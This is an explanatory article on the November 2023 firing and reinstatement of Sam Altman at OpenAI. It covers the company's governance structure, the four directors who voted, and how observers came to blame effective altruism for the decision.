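# The November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and suspicion of AI safety motives

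## What happened at OpenAI between 17 and 22 November 2023?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive and co-founder, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff then threatened to leave. Five days after the firing, Altman was back in his job, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were off the board. The directors gave almost no reasons at the time, and many people in technology and policy said that directors tied to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI, had fired Altman to slow AI down or to take control of it. This explanation also mattered outside OpenAI, because people and funders from the same movement were active in AI policy.

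### How a charity came to control the company

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. AGI is roughly a program that outperforms humans at most intellectual tasks. The founders pledged $1 billion, but by OpenAI's count it received only about $130 million, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*. Training large models costs far more than that.

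In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and give employees something like start-up equity. This "capped-profit" partnership limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could take out up to $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later rounds.

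Three law professors, Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), traced the chain of control in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*. The nonprofit was the sole owner of a small holding company, which was the general partner of OpenAI LP and so ran the partnership while the investors stayed passive. The holding company also managed a subsidiary in which Microsoft held 49 percent. The professors inferred from OpenAI's tax return that the nonprofit's economic interest was half or less. Its control therefore came from the right to manage rather than from a majority of the shares, and whoever sat on the nonprofit's board held that right.

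OpenAI's directors owed their duties to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes, as Aprill and colleagues explain, whereas directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. Every investor and employee had signed papers accepting that the mission came ahead of profit, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". So a director had no duty to avoid a decision merely because it was expected to cost investors billions. The board also had the power to declare when OpenAI had reached AGI, which mattered commercially because Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI.

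By the autumn of 2023 investors were valuing the for-profit side at $80 billion to $90 billion. Microsoft had put in $13 billion and had no seat on the board. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, whom Fortune (2023) quoted during the crisis, pointed out that the directors had all the governance rights and the investors had the money. If the staff walked out to join Altman at Microsoft, he asked, what would be the point of controlling OpenAI? (The 2023 arrangement no longer exists. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company replaced it in October 2025 with a foundation that controls a public benefit corporation.)

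### Six directors, four votes

On the morning of 17 November the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were independent directors who held no equity in OpenAI. Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to remove Altman.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Part in the removal | After the settlement |
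|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Removed | Chief executive again, no board seat |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chair | Lost his seat the same day | Back at the company, no board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted for | Off the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Voted for | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for | Off the board |
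| Helen Toner | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Voted for | Off the board |

Four people could do this under OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016, which are included in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's charity regulator. The bylaws made the directors the nonprofit's only voting members. Acting as members, a majority could remove any director, with or without cause, by signing a written consent, with no meeting or advance notice. The board could also dismiss any officer without cause. A special board meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director, but four directors could avoid holding one by first removing Altman and Brockman from the board by written consent. The four who remained could then dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous consent.

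It is unclear whether the directors followed exactly that route, and the text may have changed by 2023. The 2016 bylaws allowed at most seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so the bylaws had probably been amended by then.

Four votes would not have been a majority a year earlier. The eight directors in 2019 were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Reid Hoffman (LinkedIn's co-founder), Shivon Zilis (an executive at Musk's company Neuralink) and Holden Karnofsky (who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy). Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, was a director by 2021. Toner replaced Karnofsky late that year, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which relies on changes to OpenAI's website. The board then had nine members, so a majority required five votes.

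Then three directors left within a few months of each other. Hoffman and Zilis left in March 2023, and Hurd followed after announcing a run for president, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) reported that July. The Economist dated the board's fall to six members to 2022, which does not fit these dates. Hoffman said publicly that he was avoiding the appearance of a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded a competing AI company. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) cited unnamed sources who said Altman had insisted that he leave. If they were right, Altman pushed out a director who might have had the standing to stop the vote. According to the same report, Altman tried to add new directors in the months before his dismissal, but the empty seats had not been filled by November.

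### From Friday to Wednesday

The board may have voted a day before the announcement. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter summary of a later account, dates the vote to Thursday 16 November, when Altman was speaking at a summit of Asia-Pacific business leaders in San Francisco.

**Friday 17 November.** According to Brockman, the board's chair, the directors asked Altman to join a video call at noon and left Brockman out of it. Sutskever told Altman that he was fired, and a little later told Brockman, on a separate call, that he was off the board. Brockman posted this account that night, and O'Brien (2023) reported it for the Associated Press in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had learned of the decision only minutes before Altman did.

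The board then published an announcement saying that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would become interim chief executive, and Brockman would give up the chair but remain president. Within hours, Brockman wrote to the staff that he was quitting. Three senior researchers also left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

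By the evening of Saturday 18 November, OpenAI's executives were negotiating over Altman's return and the resignation of the whole board. Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital reportedly wanted him back. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt. According to press reports, the directors agreed in principle to step down, then let the deadline pass.

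On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, was now working to bring both men back. The directors looked for someone else. Two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly declined the job. Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and now ran its rival Anthropic, refused to discuss a deal that might have merged the two companies. The board settled on Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Dozens of employees announced they were resigning.

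On **Monday 20 November**, Microsoft offered Altman a new AI research group to lead, where Brockman, Pachocki and the other researchers who had left on Friday would join him. Angry employees could now credibly threaten to quit because they had somewhere to go. In an open letter, they said they would follow Altman to Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned. More than 500 had signed when Understanding AI published *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* that day, and the count later reached 745 of about 770 employees, or 97 percent.

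Sutskever and Murati were among those who signed. Three days after telling Altman that he was fired, Sutskever wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and would do everything he could to reunite the company. The board had now lost the support of its only member who worked at OpenAI and of the executive it had first chosen to run the company.

The letter is strong evidence of what the staff wanted but weaker evidence about Altman's conduct. Aprill and colleagues remark that it would have meant more if the signatories had not stood to gain from the company's valuation, and few of them can have known what the directors knew.

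**Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November.** 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* reported that OpenAI had posted late on Tuesday, San Francisco time, that it had "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return. It was already Wednesday in Europe, so accounts of the crisis give both dates. Bret Taylor, former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair a new initial board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner would leave the board. Altman also made concessions. He and Brockman did not get their seats back, and he accepted an investigation into his conduct.

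Altman was formally reinstated on 29 November, according to Fortune (2023). In messages to staff that day, he and Taylor confirmed that Murati would return to her old post, that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board, and that the board would oversee an independent review of what had happened. In December, Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the review.

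### What the board explained that week

In its announcement of 17 November, the board made only one complaint against Altman. After a "deliberative review process", the directors had concluded that he was not candid with them, that this hindered them in their responsibilities, and that they no longer had confidence in him. They did not give an example, say what he had misled them about, or identify any harm that resulted. When reporters asked what he had not been candid about, OpenAI declined to answer.

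The rest of the announcement is largely about OpenAI's mission. The directors wrote that OpenAI existed to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and that they remained responsible for seeing that it did. They did not say that Altman had moved too fast or neglected safety, but a reader who knew nothing else could easily connect the two parts of the announcement and conclude that he had endangered the mission.

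Staff heard slightly more than the public did. According to one internal memo, which Fortune (2023) quoted on the Monday, the cause was a "breakdown in communications between Sam Altman and the board" and not malfeasance or the company's security and privacy practices. Another memo gave the grounds as Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency", a phrase that appears in International Business Times' *Former OpenAI Director Says He Is Still Unsure Why The Board Fired*. Both memos restated the Friday announcement without adding detail. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the removal was not a hostile takeover. At another meeting, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives gave the directors thirty minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the whole executive team would otherwise quit. The directors still gave no public explanation.

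Outsiders therefore had to guess. The Economist called the directors' reasons "murky" and thought they might have to do with new products and too little concern for safety. Fortune described a similar idea as one leading theory. The former directors later gave fuller accounts of what Altman had and had not told them, but in November people were relying on one vague sentence and what they already knew or believed about the board members. Three ideas shaped much of that guesswork.

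### Existential risk, effective altruism and effective accelerationism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual worry about AI is that a system far more capable than people will pursue a badly specified goal and nobody will be able to stop it. Some computer scientists objected that such talk distracted from the harm AI products were already doing. The worry had always been familiar at OpenAI. A 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom had helped to inspire Musk and Altman. Altman was still talking about existential dangers in 2023, so taking the risk seriously did not by itself distinguish him from the directors who fired him.

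Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Many of its adherents give to global health or animal welfare. Part of the movement prioritizes preventing catastrophe from AI, because its members think even a small reduction in the chance of extinction would be worth a great deal. The largest funder of that work was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It had given OpenAI at least $30 million in the early years. Toner and McCauley both had ties to the movement.

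Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was a loose online movement, prominent in 2023, that favoured building AI as fast as possible. The name is a play on effective altruism, and the two camps disagreed most sharply about delay. People worried about extinction thought a slower pace would allow more time to make the systems safe, while accelerationists saw the delay itself as the harm because it would postpone the cures and wealth that AI might bring.

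## Why were observers ready to see effective altruism behind the firing?

The board publicly accused Altman only of a lack of candour and gave no example, so people looked to the directors for an explanation. Two of the four who voted him out had held posts in organisations close to effective altruism, and OpenAI had spent the past year rushing products to market. These facts suggested the "EA reading", that directors with ties to effective altruism had fired Altman to slow or control AI development.

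On the Monday of the crisis, Understanding AI described the directors' connections and cited reports that the board disliked how quickly Altman was commercialising GPT-4. The writer openly assumed that the four directors "believed they were protecting humanity from future attacks by superhuman AI". He had no statement from any director saying so, and based the assumption on their connections, which were much stronger for some than for others.

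### The four directors

**Helen Toner** had worked at Open Philanthropy and several other groups linked to effective altruism, according to Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023). In 2023 she was director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that began with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. She and McCauley sat together on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, another group in the same network. In 2020 she had written a post for an effective altruism website about staying motivated when the world's problems feel heavy.

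Her predecessor on OpenAI's board was Holden Karnofsky, her former boss and the head of the movement's largest AI funder. He had resigned to avoid a conflict of interest because his wife was one of the OpenAI researchers who had left to found Anthropic. Nothing about this was secret or improper, but it could easily look as if the seat belonged to the movement.

**Tasha McCauley** was on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that incubates effective altruist nonprofits and received more than $11 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Earlier in 2023, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, perhaps the best-known effective altruist, had named her one of a small group of "senior figures" in the movement. Effective altruism has no membership roll, so these ties were about the best evidence an outsider could have that she belonged to it.

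The evidence linking **Adam D'Angelo** to effective altruism is much thinner. Semafor said he also had "deep ties" to the movement because he had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook in its early years, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company Asana, and had repeatedly voiced similar concerns about AI. A day later, Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* noted that Semafor had linked to no example of those concerns. It also reported that none of the long-time effective altruists consulted thought D'Angelo was one, and that the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, had 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. Counting mentions is a crude test, since a quiet sympathiser would not show up on a forum. But working with someone and later sitting on his company's board are ordinary connections in Silicon Valley, including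 among people with no interest in the movement.

Ilya Sutskever had no known post in any effective altruist organisation. Semafor described his views on AI as "generally sympathetic to EA", and Obsolete asked whether Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking were sympathisers too, since they had also worried about machines more intelligent than people. The Atlantic reported that the rapid progress of OpenAI's models had persuaded Sutskever that AGI would arrive soon, and that he had turned his attention to preventing its dangers. Fortune (2023) repeated a story that he had burned an effigy to show OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles. His concern about AGI makes a safety motive plausible, but it does not connect him to effective altruism.

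Altman had publicly expressed the same fear. In May 2023, he, D'Angelo, Sutskever and Murati signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### OpenAI's denial

OpenAI had already addressed its directors' ties to effective altruism before the crisis. According to Semafor, the company told a journalist in September 2023 that "none of our board members are effective altruists". VentureBeat published a longer version of the statement in November, a few days before the firing, in an article about the board's power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. In it, a spokesperson said that the outside directors engaged with the movement on AI safety topics or to offer the view of someone "not closely involved in the group".

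OpenAI's denial is defensible if "effective altruist" means someone who claims the label. But its claim that the directors were not closely involved in the movement is hard to reconcile with McCauley's seat on the board of Effective Ventures. Obsolete's writer thought the movement was getting too much of the blame for the firing, but still rejected the company's claim outright. Gizmodo's *Magic Intelligence in the Sky* had ridiculed the claim while Altman was still chief executive, citing Toner's post and McCauley's board seat and describing the directors as people "who are definitely not Effective Altruists".

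The board's ties to effective altruism were in print before outsiders knew of any plan to remove Altman. Readers who looked up the directors' backgrounds on 17 November could find these ties within minutes, along with a company statement that played them down. A suspicious reader could take that statement as concealment.

### What a cautious director could object to

To attribute the firing to EA, observers also needed a grievance that could have prompted it, and there were several from the previous year. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written during the crisis by a journalist who had interviewed Altman two days before the firing, listed them. According to The Atlantic, OpenAI had released ChatGPT in 2022 less because it was sure the product would benefit society than because it feared Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. At its developer conference in November 2023, the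 company announced customisable chatbots as a first step towards agents, programs that carry out tasks with less supervision. Safety researchers worry a good deal about agents, and the announcement reportedly infuriated Sutskever.

Altman was also trying to raise billions of dollars for a new company to make AI chips. More chips would speed up AI development across the industry, while the nonprofit that employed him existed to make sure the technology arrived safely. Platformer called the conflict obvious, and worse if Altman had not told the board. The second complaint is about honesty, so a director could share it without having a view on how fast AI should develop.

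The idea that the board might stop OpenAI's work was plausible. Less than two months earlier, the same journalist had asked Toner on a conference stage whether she would really use the board's power to halt AGI development. She avoided a direct answer.

Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* also cites a New York Times report of an earlier attempt to remove Altman. According to three people familiar with the attempt, a senior scientist and other researchers had asked the board to remove him before they left to form Anthropic in 2021. Many people believed that Anthropic's founders had left because they thought OpenAI was careless about safety, although the founders had never explained their reasons clearly. If that belief was right, the November 2023 vote looked like a second, successful attempt by the same camp.

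### Toner's paper on costly signals

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper that Toner had written with colleagues. It was about a problem in diplomacy as much as in technology: how can anyone tell whether a government or company means what it promises about AI? The authors' answer was to look for costly signals, which are statements or actions that will cost the sender something if the sender backs down. In its summary, CSET lists four ways of making a signal costly:

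- **Tying hands:** a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, which damages the sender's reputation if the sender breaks it.
- **Sunk costs:** an expense that comes with the commitment from the start, such as building test facilities or complying with licensing rules.
- **Installment costs:** a price the sender will keep paying in the future, for example by submitting to continued verification.
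- **Reducible costs:** an expense up front that the sender can win back over time, such as investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

Two of the paper's three case studies are about governments, one on military AI and one on building democratic values into AI. The third is about companies that release large language models. It compares OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document published with the model that describes its risks and tests, with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. Anthropic gave up revenue by waiting, which made its professed caution more believable. According to a passage from the paper quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Anthropic had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

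People inclined to see effective altruism behind the firing could easily cite this as evidence. An OpenAI director had praised a rival's caution in a comparison unfavorable to OpenAI. She worked for a think tank that Open Philanthropy had paid to set up, and her predecessor on the board was married to one of the rival's founders.

CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, described the paper more modestly to Axios (2023). He said that it focused mainly on governments and that it was not yet clear how well the companies' signals worked. He also pointed out that Altman had often offered governments a costly signal by telling them that OpenAI's board could fire him.

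Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, relayed the New York Times's account of an email in which Altman complained that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. The worry was reasonable enough, since a regulator might well quote a director's criticism against the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work. According to the newspaper's sources, Altman then raised the question of whether she should leave the board.

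The paper shows that Toner thought a competitor had handled a product release more responsibly than OpenAI had. But the quarrel over it is also central to the former directors' own explanation, that they fired Altman because they could not trust what he told them. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports an interview in which Toner said that, after the paper came out, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Altman reportedly called his conduct "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone.

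Toner also said that by then the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about whether to fire Altman. If her dates are right, the paper cannot have started that discussion, although the dispute that followed may have sped it up. An outsider who knew only that Toner and Altman had fallen out over a paper on AI safety would naturally assume that they disagreed about safety itself.

### "Consistent with the mission"

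During the talks about Altman's return, Toner said that the destruction of OpenAI could be consistent with the board's mission. The remark was easy to misuse as an explanation of the firing, and it became stronger as it was repeated. In Al-Sibai's version, Toner held that destroying the company would be *more* consistent with the mission than having Altman back as chief executive. To people who suspected fanaticism, she seemed to be confessing that she would wreck the most successful AI company in the world on principle.

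Toner explained the remark in December, in a Wall Street Journal interview that Fortune (2023) summarised. An OpenAI lawyer had told her that the firing might bring the company down, and that unless she resigned immediately she would breach her fiduciary duties, the legal obligations to act in the interest of the organisation she served. She saw this as an attempt to intimidate her, and made the remark in reply. The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI," says Helen Toner* summarises her argument that the nonprofit's mission did not by definition require the for-profit company.

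She had a good case on the legal point, since the directors owed their duties to the charity. OpenAI's charter even allows that the company could fulfil its mission by helping others build beneficial AGI. A board that could never accept losing the company would also have had little power over it, because a chief executive with a loyal staff could always threaten to bring it down.

It was still a disastrous thing to say to employees whose jobs and shares were at stake, and it shows that Toner was willing to contemplate an enormous financial loss rather than give way. But she said it after the vote, in answer to a lawyer's threat, and she was describing what the board was allowed to risk, not a goal. The remark doesn't explain why the board fired Altman.

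The appointment of Emmett Shear as interim chief executive also seemed to fit an effective altruist motive. DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (2023) observed that he shared some of the directors' fears about AI, and suggested that effective altruist ideals might have influenced the firing. The board may have picked him because it wanted a cautious leader, but by Sunday it was also running out of candidates, which could also explain the choice. On Friday, before anything had gone wrong for them, the directors had chosen Murati, one of Altman's own executives. That choice is better evidence of what they wanted, and it does not look like a plan to stop the company's work.

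Shear himself rejected the inference. After his appointment, he wrote on X that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that", but he did not say what the reasoning was.

### Suspicion before the crisis

Effective altruism had had a bad year since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the most famous effective altruists and had said he was making money quickly to give it away. About two weeks before OpenAI's board acted, a jury convicted him of defrauding customers of billions of dollars. Platformer wrote that the movement's reputation had "cratered" along with his fortunes. This was a journalist's impression rather than a survey result, but Gizmodo also wrote that many people had tried to distance themselves from the movement since FTX's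 collapse, and treated OpenAI's denial as an example.

After FTX, people were ready to see the same pattern at OpenAI. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had done great damage while claiming to act for the general good, and now a few directors with similar friends had put tens of billions of dollars of other people's money at risk in the name of humanity. Semafor called the OpenAI affair the effective altruism movement's second major crisis in a year and argued that effective altruists were cut off from practical expertise. It said that Bankman-Fried had surrounded himself with fellow believers and ignored normal ways of judging risk, and that OpenAI's board had apparently fired Altman without consulting lawyers or communications staff.

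In response, Obsolete pointed out that Bankman-Fried had once been Semafor's largest outside investor, with $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch, and that Semafor's article did not mention this. Obsolete also argued that the parallel was backwards. In April 2018, effective altruists at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, had tried to force him out because of his dishonesty and recklessness. They lacked the power to do it and resigned together. They also warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he was a trustee of the US branch, but he stayed on that board until 2019.

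On this view, the lesson of FTX for an effective altruist was to act early against a founder whose word could not be relied on. There is no direct evidence that Toner or McCauley had Alameda in mind. But the history shows that ties to the movement could have contributed to Altman's removal for a reason other than wanting to slow AI down.

Suspicion had also reached Washington. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) listed some of the placements. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young each had a fellow. They were the three chief allies of Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, who was directing Congress's inquiry into AI regulation. Another fellow had come straight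 from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for committees of both houses of Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service paid several of the congressional fellows with money from Open Philanthropy.

The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay for fellows in government. For comparison, Lazzaro noted that five large technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. The critics in Politico's reporting feared that attention to distant catastrophes would draw Congress away from rules that would constrain AI companies now. Lazzaro presented the fellowships as Silicon Valley's way of quietly influencing officials from the inside.

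This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which a company or group shapes rules for its own advantage. People had similar doubts about the technology executives who told the Senate that autumn that they welcomed regulation. The charge also had some academic support from an ethnographic study, cited by Semafor, in which researchers at UCLA and Princeton found that many of the safety community's policy recommendations amounted to letting companies regulate themselves, much as OpenAI and Microsoft already favoured.

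Understanding AI's writer accepted Politico's facts but thought the article had Moskovitz's motive backwards, calling him "an ideologue, not a rent-seeker." In the writer's view, Moskovitz invested in OpenAI and Anthropic because he sincerely feared a rogue superintelligence, and he did not pay for fellowships to protect those investments.

The firing made the commercial version of the suspicion harder to believe. If effective altruists had been promoting fear of AI to benefit companies like OpenAI, directors from the movement would have been very unlikely to endanger the planned sale of employees' shares. But the firing fitted the ideological version very well, in which believers had placed themselves in positions of power and would use them whatever the consequences. Someone who distrusted Open Philanthropy's people in October for being too close to OpenAI could still distrust them in November,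 now for nearly destroying the company.

OpenAI's commercial partners had shown little of this distrust. Earlier that month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had cited OpenAI's nonprofit ownership as a reason to trust it more than Meta, which he described as controlled by one person.

### From ties to motive

Observers could reasonably start with the directors' affiliations. A director who has worked for Open Philanthropy is more likely than most to think that AI companies move too fast, and more likely to fire someone over it. An observer would therefore have been right to take a safety motive more seriously at OpenAI than at an ordinary software company, before learning anything else about the decision.

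How much the directors' background supports the safety explanation depends on how common other reasons for firing a chief executive are. Suppose, with invented figures, that out of every 100 boards that dismiss a chief executive, 30 do so because he misled them and one because his product is dangerous. If the directors' background makes the safety motive ten times as common, dishonesty is still more likely by three to one. If it makes the safety motive forty times as common, safety becomes more likely. Nobody knows the true multiplier for a board as unusual as OpenAI's, which had a legal duty to put its mission first. Once the affiliations have gone into the estimate, observers cannot count them again as evidence about this particular vote, because Toner would have had the same employment history whether or not Altman had lied to her.

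The vote count also weakens the EA explanation. Toner and McCauley could not remove Altman without D'Angelo and Sutskever, whose ties to the movement were slight and who had both co-founded companies worth billions of dollars. Obsolete thought it a stretch to suppose that two effective altruists had somehow converted the others. Sutskever's own fears about AGI could explain his vote, but that would make safety the motive, not effective altruism. D'Angelo's vote is even harder to attribute to effective altruism, since he stayed on the board that took Altman back.

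Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote the internal memo that blamed a breakdown in communication, and Platformer's longer quotation shows that he also ruled out anything to do with the company's safety practices. He had no obvious reason to protect the directors, though he did have customers to reassure. Shear's denial was second-hand, because he had not been on the board when it voted. When she resigned, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI’s work". She had a reputation to protect, and several people replied that she had managed to say nothing. Sutskever's comment to staff the day after the firing points the other way. He said the removal had been necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity, and some employees took him to mean that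 the company was going too fast.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the issue was trust and not AI safety, but also that the purpose of firing Altman was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". A director who expects AI to become dangerous has an unusually strong reason to care whether the chief executive tells her the truth, because the board relies on his reports to oversee the company. Ties to effective altruism could have made Altman's alleged dishonesty seem more serious to Toner and McCauley without making either of them want to slow the company down. The EA reading also requires evidence that the directors wanted slower or different AI development and fired Altman to get it, which their affiliations could not provide.

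## How did the reading spread among investors, journalists and policy people?

OpenAI's directors did not fully explain the firing that week, so other people supplied a motive. The Washington Times (2023) noted the lack of a full explanation on the first day. Within two days, a well-known chief executive had raised the possibility of a coup by effective altruists. Within four days, national publications were connecting the firing to effective altruism, and policy people in Washington were discussing the connection.

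Platformer thought the directors' silence had made Altman the hero of the story. The silence also left people to infer the cause by elimination, because OpenAI's chief operating officer and its new interim chief executive each ruled out some causes without naming the real one. For example, the Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023), an opinion article published before Altman's return, cited an executive's assurance that the board had not acted over malfeasance, inferred that the complaint about candour was a pretext, and concluded that the real cause was ideology. But it omitted that the executive's memo had also ruled out the company's safety practices. The argument is also flawed because a board can lose trust in a chief executive who has done nothing illegal.

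### The first weekend

Effective altruists quickly noticed that two of the four remaining directors, Toner and McCauley, were associated with their movement. Someone pointed this out in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, a thread on the EA Forum.

The accusation reached a much larger audience through Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. He posted on X less than 48 hours after the firing, according to CoinGape's *Coinbase CEO to OpenAI Board*. "If this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", he wrote, the board had just destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is an accelerationist insult for people who want AI to slow down. Armstrong offered no evidence and made his claim conditional, but CoinGape reported that he suspected foul play.

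Armstrong's phrase conflated a philanthropic movement, a wish for delay and a field of research, as did other commentators. Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, a newsletter article from around the time of Shear's appointment, described a "policy-obsessed, panic-oriented, and fantasy-prone" class of people known as safetyists, decels, doomers or effective altruists. The writer conceded that these groups did not fully overlap and that the labels did not fit every director, but treated the groups as one network with common friends and ideas. A reader who accepted this would place people who wanted companies to test their models in the same camp as people who wanted to stop AI development.

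Such a story was useful to effective accelerationists because it gave them a defeated enemy. After Altman's return, The Free Press reported that the accelerationists were now in control, and cited a source who said that almost all of the 770 employees who had threatened to quit shared their mindset. One unnamed source is weak evidence for so broad a claim, and the claim fits badly with the fact that Murati, who had publicly warned of extinction from AI, signed the staff letter.

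### An investor's op-ed

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who described himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, gave the bluntest version. In *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Information, he wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, and its misapplication, could have set back benefits of AI such as free doctors for everyone and almost free tutors for every child. He also mocked Toner's job title at Georgetown as the kind of credential that gives people a false sense of understanding entrepreneurs. The op-ed refers to "the weekend drama", and a photo caption calls Altman the former chief executive, so it probably appeared in the two or three days before the settlement.

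The Information disclosed Khosla's investment alongside the article. He stood to lose a lot if OpenAI collapsed, which is a reason to discount his opinion of the directors, though it doesn't make him wrong. The larger weakness is that he gave no evidence of why they voted as they did. He inferred their motive from their beliefs and the damage from the outcome.

Khosla's main argument did not depend on effective altruism. He thought that founders should lead their companies and that the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones. Someone with this view would object to almost any board that removed a founder, including one that had caught the founder lying. Khosla had been relaxed about OpenAI's unusual governance until the directors used the powers it gave them. Semafor reported that at an AI conference the week before, he said people got "hung up on structure" and that it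 didn't matter if you were changing the world.

### From two directors to the whole board

On Monday 20 November, in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, Roberts (2023) compared the crisis with FTX's in Fortune's cryptocurrency newsletter. Two start-ups with links to effective altruism, each run by a man named Sam, had fallen into crisis a year apart. Roberts called the shared name a coincidence and said it was hard to know how much effective altruism had contributed to the trouble at OpenAI, but he thought it a safe bet that the affair would make the movement less popular. He was probably right, since an accusation can damage a movement's reputation before anyone establishes whether it is true.

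Semafor published the fullest press version of this reading the next day. It reported a growing backlash and described Altman and Microsoft as outmanoeuvring "the effective altruists on the board". It mostly criticised the movement for lacking practical expertise, which could be true whether the directors were worried about dangerous AI or about a dishonest chief executive. As evidence of an industry backlash, it quoted two investors, but one of them, Khosla, had spoken before the firing, about corporate structure.

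The other was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had put millions into AI start-ups and nonprofits linked to effective altruism. He told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should not rely on them to work as intended. Semafor presented this as a prominent backer questioning whether companies should be run on the philosophy. But Tallinn's criticism was of voluntary schemes, and someone who wanted governments to impose binding rules on AI companies because he took the risk seriously could say the same. Tallinn also did not claim to know why the board had acted. He said he was still confused, and mentioned a prediction market, where people bet on future events, whose bettors had come to expect the affair to be bad for AI risk.

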